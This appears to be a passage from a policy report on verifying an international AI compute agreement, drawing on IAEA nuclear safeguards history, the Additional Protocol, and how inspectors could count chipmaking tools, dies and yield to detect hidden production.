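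Monitoring devices of that kind are also years away. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. Ansari warns that chipmaking may not stay concentrated for much longer than that. Lists of tools and visits to fabs require no new chips, so they could begin much earlier.

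### Five things an inspectorate could count

An inspectorate must also choose its accountable items, the things it counts. Fissile material is an unusually good choice because every nuclear weapon needs it, inspectors can weigh it, and its radiation helps instruments detect it. Each of the five candidates in the chip industry lacks at least one of these advantages.

| Item | Necessary for AI chips? | Countable? | Hard to substitute? | Visible? |
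|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography tools | Yes | Yes, by serial number | Partly; older tools can do the same work more slowly | Yes; they are very large and need a fab around them |
| Wafers | Yes | Yes, but nearly all chips start on them | No; any suitable blank will do | No |
| Logic dies | Yes | Yes, if each has its own identifier | Partly; several weaker dies can replace a strong one | No |
| High-bandwidth memory | For most leading designs | Yes, by stack | Partly; other memory works, usually less well | No |
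| Finished accelerators (AI chips ready for use) | They are the AI chips | Yes, by serial number | Partly; a larger number of weaker chips may do | Only in large data centres |

Of the items on the list, lithography tools are the easiest to find and the hardest to move, and they are the only ones that exist before a fab makes its first chip. But counting them gives only an upper limit on production and does not show whether they were used to make phone chips or AI chips in a given month.

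Blank wafers are too generic to reveal much until a fab starts printing on them. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the chip industry's raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking.

Logic dies are much closer to what an agreement would limit, but even the largest are about the size of a postage stamp, and thousands would fit in a suitcase. Satellite analysts and customs officers are unlikely to notice them, so inspectors would have to start counting inside the fab.

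HBM distinguishes AI chips from phone chips better than any other item in the table, since most of the supply goes into AI chips. However, AI chips can be built without HBM, and the US company Groq has sold some that hold their data on the logic die instead.

The agreement is really about finished accelerators, but a count that starts with them would miss dies that someone removed before packaging. Missing accelerators are also hard to find. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

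None of the five can play the role that fissile material plays in nuclear safeguards, because none stays the same from the start of production to the end. Plutonium that enters a reprocessing plant must either leave it or still be there, and inspectors can measure it in kilograms at every stage. A scanner isn't used up in making chips, and a wafer may give 60 good dies or none. To estimate how many wafers the tools can process and how many working chips those wafers will give, inspectors need to know the speed of the scanners and the share of dies that work, and the operator knows both far better than they do. Chips also lose their value with age. One that is impressive now will be obsolete within a decade, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in 2050 as it is today.

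An inspectorate would need at least two sets of accounts, one for the tools and fabs that determine capacity and one for the dies and HBM that make up the output. If a fab's scanners could print 30,000 wafers a month but the fab declared 15,000, inspectors would know to ask about the difference.

### What a fab's records show

Fabs already keep detailed records for their own purposes, and six of them would matter most to an inspector.

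The **tool list** gives the type, serial number and location of each machine, which inspectors can compare with the sales records of foreign and domestic toolmakers. Scher and colleagues define chipmaking equipment to include deposition, etching, measuring, testing and packaging machines. The list should include these as well as scanners, because a fab with far more etching capacity than its declared scanners need may have undeclared scanners elsewhere.

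**Wafer starts** are the blank wafers that enter production each month. Inspectors can check this figure against the scanners' logs. If a design needs 70 exposures per wafer, the logs should show 2.1 million exposures for 30,000 wafers.

**Masks** are the plates that hold a chip's circuit patterns. An advanced chip has dozens of layers, each with its own mask, and the full set is specific to one design. A complete inventory of masks would show inspectors what the fab can print, which they need to know to enforce a list of authorised designs. The inventory would also be among the fab's most sensitive documents.

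**Yield** is the share of dies that pass the fab's tests. Tehranipoor (2018) points out in *Hardware Metering*, a set of lecture slides on chip security, that the foundry itself decides or predicts this figure. Yield is usually low when a process is new and rises with experience, so an unexpected value is not suspicious in itself.

**Scrap** includes wafers that break or are spoiled during production and dies that fail testing. **Shipments** are the good dies sent to the packaging plant.

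Chip designers have worried about these records for years. Koushanfar's survey *Hardware Metering* explains that a foundry needs a complete description of a chip to make it, so it could also make extra copies and sell them. Nvidia therefore has its own reasons to want an honest count from TSMC, and inspectors can compare Nvidia's orders with the foundry's figures. They would not have this check if the designer and the foundry were both working for the same government.

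Many chips already have an identifier that could help. During testing, before the wafer is cut into dies, the fab burns a number into tiny fuses on each die. This number usually records the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on it. The blog post *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, by nacicankaya, explains that an inspector can read the number through test pins on the circuit board without opening the chip's package. A blown fuse cannot be restored, so a smuggler could spoil the number but not change it to one of their choice without working directly on the bare silicon.

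The post infers from industry practice that TSMC has a record of all these numbers, and urges the company to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the record's contents, but if anyone later altered an entry, the two would no longer match. The industry body SEMI has promoted similar ideas. Its *Silicon Provenance* describes a "digital thread from raw wafer to final device" that lets companies confirm where a chip came from.

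A fingerprint protects a record from later changes, but it can't correct a record that was false when the fab wrote it. The fab also programs the serial numbers itself, so it could give two dies the same number or leave a die out. Scher and Thiergart warn that basic serial numbers would not stop a determined adversary. Ansari argues that because no hardware can be made completely tamper-proof, governments should aim for the IAEA's standard, under which tampering leaves evidence.

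### How a yield figure can hide 90,000 dies

Suppose a fab starts 30,000 wafers a month and each has room for 60 large AI dies:

**30,000 × 60 = 1,800,000 candidate dies a month**

In reality 70% of them work, but the fab declares a yield of 65%. It reports 1,170,000 good dies, ships exactly that number to the packaging plant and keeps the rest:

**(70% − 65%) × 1,800,000 = 90,000 hidden dies a month**

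The records all agree with one another, so inspectors who know only that a yield between 65% and 70% is plausible have no reason to object. The fab could hide 1.08 million dies a year, equal to about 5% of Epoch AI's world total of frontier AI chips. If AI dies took up only 12% of the fab's wafers, roughly their share of advanced production in 2025, the fab could still hide 10,800 a month.

The plutonium balance of a large reprocessing plant has the same weakness, but dies are easier to account for than plutonium in solution because each one, working or defective, is a separate object. Inspectors can therefore ask to see all 1.8 million dies instead of estimating yield.

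| What inspectors have | What the fab must account for | What happens to the 90,000 hidden dies |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer starts and declared yield | 1,170,000 good dies | Nothing looks wrong |
| An identifier for every die as well | 630,000 dies listed as failures | Nothing looks wrong at the fab, but a hidden die that turns up in a data centre has the number of a "failure" |
| Witnessed destruction of all failures as well | 630,000 physical failures | The fab has only 540,000 to destroy |

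With identifiers alone, inspectors can prove diversion only if they later find one of the missing chips. If they also witness the scrapping, they can detect diversion in the month it happens. For finished AI chips, Scher and colleagues already propose counting a broken or surplus chip as a working one until the technical body has certified its destruction. The example applies the same rule one stage earlier.

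If every failed die has to be destroyed in front of a witness, it also doesn't matter where the fab sets its pass mark. Designers often switch off a die's few faulty sections and sell it as a cheaper model, so a die with small faults can still be useful. Without the rule, a fab could set its pass mark unusually high, list thousands of slightly imperfect dies as failures and use them in a secret data centre.

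Inspectors could check the yield without handling every die. After a machine saws up a wafer, the pieces sit on a sheet of sticky tape. Another machine picks off the good dies and leaves the failures behind, so inspectors could count the gaps. If the true yield is 65%, the sheets would have an average of 39 gaps. If the fab is hiding dies, the average would be 42.

The fab might fill the gaps with dummies. One in seven of its 630,000 "failures" would be fake, and inspectors who examined 20 at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one dummy. If the fab hid only 1,000 dies a month, inspectors would have to examine about 1,900 to have the same chance.

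A better strategy for the fab would be to run wafers that it never records. An extra 600 wafers a month, or 2% of production, would give it 25,200 unlisted good dies and 10,800 genuine failures to use as fillers elsewhere. Serial numbers and witnessed scrapping would not catch this, because both cover only recorded wafers. Inspectors would need an independent count of the wafers entering the line, either from sealed counters at the start or from scanner logs that the operator cannot edit. At 70 exposures per wafer, the extra wafers would add 42,000 exposures a month to those logs.

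HBM sales provide a further check outside the fab. If each accelerator needs six stacks, the 90,000 hidden dies would need 540,000 stacks a month. As long as three foreign companies make nearly all HBM, a purchase that large would be very hard to keep out of their sales records. The check would be weaker if the state had its own HBM industry.

### Inspecting ordinary chipmaking

A chipmaker could fairly object that a comprehensive declaration would put phones, laptops and cars under an arms-control regime. Inspectors would spend much of their time in fabs where most of the work was unrelated to their task. Nuclear safeguards also cover civilian industry, but that is justified because separated plutonium from a civilian plant can be used in a bomb. By contrast, nobody can practically train a frontier model on a warehouse of phone processors.

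Scher and colleagues reply that the effects on other products would be small. Their draft does not restrict trade between members in other advanced chips, and they consider AI chips easy to recognise by their large HBM capacity and their circuits for multiplying matrices, the main calculation in AI.

AI chips are harder to distinguish from other chips at a fab than as finished products. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is attached to the logic die only during packaging, so an inspector looking at a wafer won't see any. Phone processors also contain circuits for matrix multiplication, called neural processing units, and the draft's definition of AI chips includes these units. Scher and colleagues admit that no clear line separates AI chips from others. They avoid this problem in data centres by measuring a cluster's total computing power, which isn't possible at a fab because the chips haven't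 yet been assembled into clusters.

Die size is a more practical way to identify AI chips. A wafer holds about 60 of the largest AI dies but several hundred phone processors, and an inspector can see the difference without learning anything about the circuits. A state could evade this check by dividing its AI processor into many small dies and joining them in the package, as some designers already do for commercial reasons. Inspectors would then have to compare masks with declared designs or follow the dies to the packaging plant.

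The burden on ordinary chipmaking would therefore depend on how much the agreement required of each fab. All advanced fabs could declare their tools, wafer starts and mask sets, while only fabs making AI designs on the list would have to account for every die and destroy failed ones in front of a witness. A phone-chip fab would have to let inspectors confirm that it made phone chips, but it would not have to keep its failed dies for witnessed destruction.

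### Thresholds that go out of date

The meaning of "advanced" changes every few years, whereas plutonium-239 has a fixed physical definition. Ansari reports that the computing power used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, increasing by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. The European Union's AI Act applies extra rules above a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and some analysts already want to raise that threshold tenfold.

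Thresholds may also need to be lowered as algorithms improve. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) point out that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability, so a limit that is safe today may become too generous. They suggest that a panel of experts revise the limits regularly, or that regulators be able to change them quickly, as the European Commission can under the AI Act without a full parliamentary vote. The panel would lower the threshold when a new model matched the performance of an older one with less computing. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that tests of AI ability are still imprecise and that the panel would need to leave a large safety margin. In MIRI's *Summary* of the Scher and Thiergart report, states would likewise revise what counts as AI computing hardware as algorithms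 improve.

A threshold for tools should last longer than one for training, because scanners stay in use for decades and a new generation takes many years to develop. The threshold could still fail if a new manufacturing method emerges. Canon, for example, sells a machine that stamps circuit patterns onto a wafer instead of projecting them with light. A definition based on what a tool can print would cover this machine, but one based on wavelength would not. The threshold could also fail if simpler chips become good enough. Koopmanschap and Barten expect controls on fabs to weaken as the computing power needed for a violation falls, because smaller and less sophisticated fabs would then be sufficient. They therefore recommend tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips.

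Each revision also needs approval. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the technical body may change definitions, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. Either country could therefore block a revision that would add a group of fabs located mostly on its own territory.

Negotiators could reduce such disputes by making the declaration broad from the start and adjusting only the inspections. One precedent is the IAEA's effective kilogram, which determines how often inspectors may visit a plant but not whether the plant must be declared. A 28-nanometre fab that makes chips for cars might submit its tool list once a year and receive one short visit. If older chips later became useful for training AI, the inspectorate could visit more often, and it would already know where the fab was and which tools it had.

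## Undeclared nuclear sites and the Additional Protocol

A state can leave things out of its declaration, however much the agreement requires it to declare. In the early 1990s the IAEA faced three states whose declarations were incomplete or might have been. It learned of Iraq's hidden plants only after the Gulf War, found within months that North Korea had made a false statement, and spent about two years establishing what South Africa had made. These cases led to the Additional Protocol of 1997.

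### Iraq's hidden plants

Iraq had accepted comprehensive safeguards, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They saw three declared facilities there: two research reactors and a fuel laboratory. After the 1991 Gulf War, a UN Security Council resolution gave the agency much wider powers in Iraq, and inspectors discovered secret nuclear work in the other buildings. According to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history funded by the US Department of Energy, Iraqi scientists had irradiated uranium, separated plutonium from it, and tested uranium enrichment equipment.

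Iraq had put its larger plants elsewhere. At Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat it was installing electromagnetic separators, which send uranium ions through a magnetic field so that the lighter uranium-235 curves more tightly and lands in a separate collector. It also had a uranium conversion plant at Al Jesira, a centrifuge plant at Al Furat and a site for developing the weapon. Some of these sites were not yet running.

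Iraq broke its agreement by hiding nuclear material, but much of the programme was legal to conceal:

- **Uranium.** Iraq declared the concentrate it had imported from Niger and Portugal and did not misuse it. The secret programme used more than 100 tons that Iraq had produced itself at Al Qaim, which it did not have to report at that stage of processing.
- **Construction.** Iraq had no firm duty to report a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material went in, so it could build Al Furat and Ash Sharqat without telling anyone.
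- **Equipment.** Iraq bought power supplies, centrifuge parts and designs for conversion plants abroad. Neither the sellers nor Iraq had to report these purchases to the IAEA.
- **Workshops.** Factories that made magnets or centrifuge rotors handled no uranium and were therefore outside the agreement.

Inspectors found the programme through their new powers and through intelligence. Before the first team left Vienna, it received a briefing about Tarmiya, where at least one government already suspected enrichment. Governments guided later teams to hidden equipment and a store of documents. The inspectors also took swipe samples for the first time, wiping surfaces with cloths so a laboratory could look for tiny particles of uranium and measure how enriched each one was.

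Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the agency could have followed up the tip about Tarmiya a year earlier, because it would have needed much stronger evidence to justify a special inspection. Governments intercepting Iraq's centrifuge purchases before the war had not shared what they knew with the agency. Iraq is good evidence of how much ordinary inspections could miss, but the search that uncovered the programme depended on Iraq's military defeat.

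### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea's comprehensive safeguards agreement took effect on 10 April 1992. The country had already been running nuclear plants without them, so inspectors had to check from the start whether its first declaration was complete. At Yongbyon it declared a small reactor and a "radiochemical laboratory", which was in fact a large reprocessing plant. North Korea said operators had removed only a few dozen damaged fuel elements from the reactor and had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium from them in a single run.

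Inspectors sampled the plutonium and took swipe samples from the sealed cabinets where staff had handled it. The results suggested several reprocessing runs. Laboratories can date plutonium because one of its isotopes, plutonium-241, steadily decays into americium, which reprocessing removes. The more americium a sample contains relative to its remaining plutonium-241, the more time has passed since reprocessing, so material from a single run should give a single date.

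The United States suspected that North Korea had unloaded up to a full reactor core in 1989, and gave the IAEA satellite images of two structures near the plant that looked like disguised stores for radioactive waste. Samples of the waste would have helped inspectors work out how much plutonium the country had made, but North Korea refused access, saying the sites were military.

The agency's head, Hans Blix, then formally requested a special inspection. The only previous one had been in Romania, at the government's request. North Korea refused, and refused again when the Board gave it three months to comply. It also threatened to leave the NPT. The Board found North Korea in breach of its agreement and reported it to the Security Council, which could not make it comply. Talks with the United States led to a freeze on the Yongbyon plants under IAEA supervision, but the dispute over past production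 remained unsettled.

North Korea is a much better test of ordinary safeguards than Iraq, because inspectors there worked under a normal comprehensive agreement. They showed that the declaration was false, though not by how much. Their task was easier because the suspected activity had taken place at or next to declared plants. If North Korea had reprocessed the fuel at a secret plant in another province, inspectors would have had no cabinets to take swipe samples from.

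### Reconstructing South Africa's inventory

South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991 and signed a comprehensive safeguards agreement that September. Like North Korea, it had already run nuclear plants outside safeguards, and South Africa's included uranium enrichment plants. The IAEA's member states asked the agency to verify that South Africa's inventory was complete, which meant reconstructing past production as well as checking the material in storage.

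Such a reconstruction can never be exact. Inspectors can compare the uranium-235 that went into an enrichment plant with the amount in its product and waste, but small errors in old records add up. If a plant has left 250 tonnes of depleted uranium as waste and the recorded average enrichment of that waste is wrong by 0.01 percentage points, the error amounts to 25 kg of uranium-235, or one significant quantity.

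South Africa let inspectors visit any place they thought necessary and take environmental samples. Its first report did not mention nuclear weapons, but the inspectors investigated two suspicious sites. One was a shaft for nuclear tests in the Kalahari Desert, hidden under a concrete pad used for vehicle maintenance. The other was an abandoned laboratory for experiments with nuclear chain reactions, just outside the fence of the Pelindaba nuclear centre.

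The IAEA pressed South Africa to explain these sites and discrepancies in its inventory. In 1993 South Africa disclosed that it had built six nuclear weapons and taken them apart. Rosenthal and colleagues think the agency's pressure contributed to the decision to disclose this. The IAEA added weapons specialists to its team and interviewed former managers and workers. It eventually found no indication that the inventory was incomplete.

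The South African case shows that inspectors can credibly judge whether a state's declaration is complete if the state opens its records, sites and staff to them. They had far less information in North Korea, where the government had something to hide. To work in both kinds of state, an agreement would have to give inspectors some of the access that South Africa volunteered.

### What the IAEA could change by itself

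The Board first used powers it already had. In February 1992 it reaffirmed that the agency could carry out special inspections, although it expected them "only on rare occasions". The same year it told states to provide design information on new plants much earlier. In early 1993 it set up a voluntary scheme for reporting exports of nuclear equipment.

Late in 1993 the agency began a broader review, called Programme 93+2 because its proposals were due within two years. Its staff examined the cost and legal basis of each measure and tested environmental sampling in 12 countries. They divided the measures into two parts.

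| Part 1: possible under existing agreements | Part 2: needed new authority from each state |
|---|---|
| Environmental samples at places inspectors could already visit | Environmental samples at other places |
| Analysis of satellite images and published information | Declarations about nuclear research at places outside declared facilities |
| Remote monitoring with cameras and instruments | Declarations about manufacturers of nuclear equipment |
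| | Wider access at short notice, and visas for repeated entry |

INFCIRC/153 already allowed inspectors to use "other objective methods" that had proved technically feasible, so in 1995 the Board accepted the agency's plan to take swipe samples during ordinary inspections. But the agreement did not require a state to name the factories that made its centrifuges.

The IAEA's staff did not want to rely on states allowing the Part 2 measures voluntarily, because a state could withdraw its permission at any time. They also warned against reading more authority into existing agreements than the texts clearly implied. The agency therefore drafted a separate legal instrument for each state to accept. A committee open to all IAEA members negotiated the text from July 1996 to April 1997, and the Board approved it in May.

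### What a state declares under INFCIRC/540

The model Additional Protocol, INFCIRC/540, adds to a state's safeguards agreement and prevails if the two conflict. If a state with a comprehensive agreement signs a protocol, it must accept all of the measures, but nuclear-weapon states can choose which measures to apply. The United States accepted all of them, while China and Russia accepted only those relevant to their links with non-nuclear-weapon states.

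Article 2, as reproduced in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), requires a state to describe research on the nuclear fuel cycle that it funds, authorises or controls, even if the research involves no nuclear material or takes place abroad. For other research within the country, the state only has to make "every reasonable effort" to report work on enrichment, reprocessing and certain highly radioactive wastes. Basic science is exempt. The state must now declare a government laboratory that spins centrifuge rotors without uranium, possibly years before it builds an enrichment plant.

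The state must also provide a map of each nuclear site and describe every building on it, including the contents if they are not obvious from the building's use. Under this rule, Iraq would have had to describe the buildings next to its declared reactors at Tuwaitha or lie about each one.

The state draws the boundary of each site. The IAEA's 1996 draft of the protocol would have required the agency to agree to the boundary, but the final text does not. This could matter, because South Africa's abandoned laboratory stood just outside a site's security fence. The protocol partly compensates for this by letting the agency ask about activities outside a site that the agency thinks may be connected with the work inside.

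Other declarations fill the gap that Iraq used at Al Qaim. The state reports its uranium mines and concentration plants, each one's annual capacity, and their combined output. It also reports any place that holds more than 10 tonnes of uranium not yet pure enough for fuel or enrichment. It does not have to keep detailed accounts of this material, so inspectors can only roughly compare mining with later processing.

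Finally, the state describes its plans for developing its fuel cycle over the next ten years. Most of the first declaration is due within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force, and updates are due by 15 May each year.

### Centrifuge workshops and equipment exports

Annex I of the protocol covers makers of nuclear equipment, such as centrifuge workshops, which INFCIRC/153 left out. It lists 15 activities, and the state must report where each takes place and on what scale. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010) reproduce the list in the second volume of the same history.

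The first entry covers making centrifuge rotor tubes, the thin-walled cylinders that spin inside the machine, or assembling complete centrifuges. Six more cover equipment for other enrichment methods, including the electromagnetic separators that Iraq built. The rest include heavy water, very pure graphite for reactors, machines that chop up spent fuel, and the construction of hot cells, which are shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material by remote control.

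The Additional Protocol required states, for the first time, to tell inspectors about factories that held no nuclear material and might never receive any. The requirement covers both domestic and foreign-owned manufacturers, so a state cannot avoid it by replacing imports with domestic equipment.

Under the annex, states report the "scale of operations" and do not have to account for each rotor. An inspector may learn roughly how many tubes a factory can make, but has no balance sheet showing where they all went. The annex also omits dual-use goods, which have nuclear and other uses, such as general-purpose machine tools that can shape rotors. The 1996 draft listed the production of beryllium and tritium, which can be used in weapons, but the negotiators removed both.

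Annex II lists equipment and materials whose export a state must report, such as reactor vessels, centrifuge components and heavy water. Every three months the exporting state tells the IAEA what it has sent, how much, and where the buyer intends to use it. The importing state has to confirm this only if the agency asks. Inspectors can therefore learn about one state's purchases from another state, a source they lacked while Iraq was buying its equipment.

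Annex I covers factories that make centrifuges, including centrifuges that a state makes for itself and that would not show up in exports. The Board can amend both annexes on the advice of a group of experts, and changes take effect four months later. The Board can therefore update the protocol to cover new enrichment methods without every state having to sign a new agreement.

### Where inspectors can go, and on what grounds

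Under the Additional Protocol, the agency can request access, called complementary access, anywhere in a state. The grounds for a visit and what inspectors may do there depend on the kind of place, so the protocol is more limited than the right to inspect anywhere at any time that people sometimes describe.

| Place | Grounds for a visit | What inspectors may do |
|---|---|---|
| Any place on a declared nuclear site | A selective check that nothing there is undeclared | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, apply seals |
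| Uranium mines, concentration plants, and places with unpurified uranium, exempted material or certain wastes | The same | Look around, count and measure material, take samples, examine records |
| Decommissioned nuclear facilities | Confirm that they can no longer operate | The same as on a declared site |
| Declared research sites, equipment factories and users of imported equipment | Resolve a question about the declaration, or an inconsistency in it | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, examine production and shipping records |
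| Any other place the IAEA names | The same as for research sites and factories | Take environmental samples first; look around and measure radiation if these do not settle the matter |

The agency may select a uranium mine for a check without any suspicion, but it needs a question or an inconsistency before it can visit a centrifuge factory outside a nuclear site. Article 4 also forbids it to check declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so inspectors cannot tour every declared factory each year.

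The agency normally gives at least 24 hours' written notice, with its reasons and a list of what inspectors will do. It can shorten this to two hours, or less in exceptional circumstances, for any place on a site where inspectors are already carrying out an inspection or checking a plant's design. The 1996 draft required no notice for these visits. In two hours, a state could lock away papers but probably could not remove a row of electromagnetic separators.

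Suppose a government tells the IAEA that an undeclared warehouse in another country contains centrifuges. The agency would proceed as follows:

1. It asks the state to explain, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of a visit.
2. If the answer does not settle the matter, it gives at least 24 hours' notice.
3. Inspectors arrive during working hours, usually with state officials beside them, and take environmental samples.
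4. If the results leave the question open, inspectors may look around the warehouse and use radiation detectors.

If the state cannot provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency at neighbouring places or in some other way. A state that wanted to obstruct the visit could use this exception, or move the centrifuges before the inspectors arrived. The agency could still request a special inspection under the older agreement, but if the state refused, the agency would face the same difficulty it had in North Korea.

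Environmental sampling is useful here because a state can move machines much faster than it can remove every particle they left behind. The IAEA used complementary access to take the samples that revealed uranium at Iran's undeclared sites in 2019 and 2020. But sampling would not detect centrifuges that had never contained uranium, so inspectors would have to see those or find them through records.

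The protocol also provides for wide-area sampling, in which inspectors collect air, water, soil or vegetation at a set of places to look for signs of an unknown nuclear facility in the region. The agency cannot request this sampling until the Board has approved the method and its procedures.

### Protecting secrets during a visit

Article 7 lets a state request managed access to protect commercial secrets, meet safety or security requirements, or prevent the spread of information that would help others make weapons. For example, the state might cover a control panel, or keep inspectors away from a machine whose design is secret but let them take samples nearby. The state can tell the agency in advance which places may need managed access.

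The arrangements must not prevent inspectors from getting "credible assurance" that the place has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The 1996 draft was stricter and required that inspectors be able to "determine" this. The final wording is more realistic, since a visit can rarely prove that something is absent, but it leaves more room for argument about how much inspectors need to see.

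A state can therefore negotiate how inspectors carry out a check, but it cannot cite secrecy to prevent the check. If it covers a machine, it must let inspectors establish by some other means that the machine is not enriching uranium.

### From separate plants to the whole state

Iraq had spread its programme over many sites, and no single one revealed its full extent. The IAEA therefore began to evaluate each state's nuclear activities as a whole. It compares the state's declarations with inspection results, satellite images, trade reports, scientific publications and information from other governments. During Programme 93+2, staff also mapped the known routes to a nuclear weapon so analysts could look for signs of each.

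Suppose a state declares a factory that can make 5,000 centrifuge rotors a year. Its only enrichment plant has 2,000 centrifuges, it reports no exports of rotors, and its ten-year plan includes no new plant. Each statement could be true, but together they don't explain why the state needs so many rotors. This gives the agency grounds to visit the factory and examine its production records.

The method depends on analysts noticing such combinations. When the agency presented its plans in 1994, France warned that collecting data could become an end in itself. The agency also needs leads from governments, which may have their own reasons for sharing or withholding intelligence.

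For states with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, the evaluation can lead to the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material has remained in peaceful activities. According to a table from JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, this conclusion rests on finding no indication that the state diverted declared material and no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities.

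The IAEA's figures for 2024 show how few states have reached this stage.

| States in 2024 | Number | What the IAEA concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation continuing | 61 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
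| Comprehensive agreement only | 31 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| Original small quantities protocol | 15 | No conclusion |
| Item-specific agreement | 3 | Safeguarded items remained in peaceful activities |
| Nuclear-weapon states | 5 | Material at selected facilities remained in peaceful activities or had left safeguards as the agreements allow |

The IAEA no longer draws any conclusion about the 15 states in the fourth row, because their outdated protocols limit what inspectors can check.

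The number of states with a broader conclusion stayed at 75 in 2025, with evaluations continuing in 63 others, according to a statement the EU (2026) made to the Board in June 2026. Ukraine was not among the 75, even though inspectors found no sign of a proliferation problem there, because the war prevented them from verifying some of its declared material.

At the end of 2025, 144 states had an Additional Protocol in force, and another 12 had signed one but not brought it into force, according to the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*. The IAEA collected nearly 1,000 samples and bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images that year, Xinhua reports. In its summary for 2024, the IAEA reports more than 3,000 field activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, but it does not give a separate figure for complementary access, so it is hard to judge from these totals how often inspectors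 use the protocol's new powers.

Once the agency has drawn a broader conclusion about a state, it can apply "integrated safeguards" there, which combine the older measures with those of the protocol and can reduce some routine checks. In 2024 it was doing so in 71 of the 75 states with a broader conclusion. Spent fuel is of little use to a bomb-maker without a reprocessing plant, so inspectors can check it less often if they are confident that the state has no secret plant. If they are wrong about the plant, they will also be checking the fuel too rarely.

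### What a record without known failures can show

Mauricio Baker, who led the 2025 study of AI verification discussed earlier, reviewed the history of nuclear verification in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). He concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying an AI agreement could be reduced to a level that nuclear arms control has managed successfully. How encouraging this is depends on how much evidence there is that nuclear verification has worked.

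Parts of that record look very good. Rosenthal and colleagues write that no state has made a significant diversion of nuclear material under an NPT safeguards agreement, and they credit strong checks on declared material. No non-nuclear-weapon state is publicly known to have run a secret weapons programme with an Additional Protocol in force.

The record is worse for states with comprehensive safeguards alone, even after the reforms that followed Iraq. Libya gave up a secret centrifuge programme in 2003, and in 2007 Israel bombed a building in Syria that the IAEA later judged was very likely an undeclared reactor. Neither state had an Additional Protocol in force, and both times foreign intelligence services found the evidence before the inspectors did.

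A clean record under the protocol is also weaker evidence than it seems, because its value depends on how many states tried to cheat. If none of the 75 states with a broader conclusion tried, their record is no evidence of how well inspectors detect cheating. Even if five states had tried and inspectors had caught them all, the chance of detection might be much lower than 100%. If inspectors had a 55% chance of catching each state, they would still catch all five about one time in 20.

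The states that accept the protocol are not a random sample. A government with a secret programme has good reason to stay out, as Syria did. The protocol may have deterred some states from cheating because they expected inspectors to catch them, but in the record these states look the same as those that never wanted a bomb.

Failures can also take decades to discover. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) linked three undeclared sites to a programme that lasted until the early 2000s. The list of known failures may therefore be reasonably complete for the 1990s but not for the past ten years.

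The absence of known failures is still some evidence that states with an Additional Protocol have no large hidden programmes, because intelligence agencies, journalists and defectors could have exposed one even if the IAEA missed it. This evidence grows stronger the longer they find nothing, although those same sources took years to uncover the full extent of Iraq's programme.

Cases where inspectors caught a false or incomplete declaration are better evidence of what they can do. In North Korea they disproved a declaration within about a year, using samples from a plant the state had shown them. In South Africa they investigated signs of a weapons programme that the country's first report had left out. Both cases began at or near known nuclear sites, or with a government that let inspectors go where they asked. IAEA inspectors have not, in any public case, found a secret enrichment or reprocessing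 plant far from any declared site without an outside tip.

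## Complementary access to fabs and toolmakers

A chip inspectorate with only a list of declared fabs could check every site on the list but would be unlikely to learn of one that was missing, as was the case for the IAEA before 1991. The Additional Protocol reduced that problem by making states declare the workshops that build nuclear equipment and by letting inspectors visit sites that were not on the list. A chip agreement could likewise make states declare their chip toolmakers and let inspectors visit unlisted sites.

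Published proposals contain little detail on how such access would work. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, six of which include challenge inspections (visits at short notice to check a suspicion), but they class these inspections as a way to verify what monitored data centres are doing. The annex and the visit described below are therefore illustrations based on the Additional Protocol, with invented figures.

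### An annex for toolmakers

Annex I of the Additional Protocol covers the makers of centrifuge rotors and similar equipment. The nearest equivalent for chips would cover the makers of scanners and of their main parts, which are the light source, the optics (lenses or mirrors) that focus the light, and the stage that moves the wafer beneath it with nanometre precision. A fab also needs masks and photoresist to use a scanner.

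| Maker | What it would declare | A contradiction that could lead to a visit |
|---|---|---|
| Scanners | Each machine's serial number, buyer and delivery address | The maker delivered 20 machines, but fabs list 17 |
| Light sources | Sources built, replaced and scrapped | Buyers took 26 sources for 20 scanners and 2 declared spares |
| Optics | Sets of lenses or mirrors finished, and their buyers | Immersion lenses went to a firm that declares only older models |
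| Stages | Stages finished, and their buyers | Sales continue after the buyer reports that it has stopped making scanners |
| Masks | Number of mask sets, and the fab that received each | A set went to an address with no declared fab |
| Resist | Litres of each type, by delivery address | A fab buys more than its declared exposures would use |

To illustrate the last row, suppose each exposure uses one millilitre of resist. A fab that declares 2.1 million exposures a month would need 2,100 litres. If its suppliers report deliveries of 2,500 litres, the extra 400 would be enough for 400,000 exposures, or about 5,700 wafers at 70 exposures each. Some resist is wasted or expires, so the surplus would not prove undeclared production, but it would justify asking the fab about it.

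Under the Additional Protocol, centrifuge makers have to report only the approximate scale of their work. Chip toolmakers produce so few machines that a chip annex could require them to report serial numbers. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a precedent for closer monitoring of equipment makers. Under the deal, the IAEA was to monitor centrifuge production areas continuously, and Iran needed UN approval for a wide range of nuclear purchases abroad, according to Baker's history of nuclear verification.

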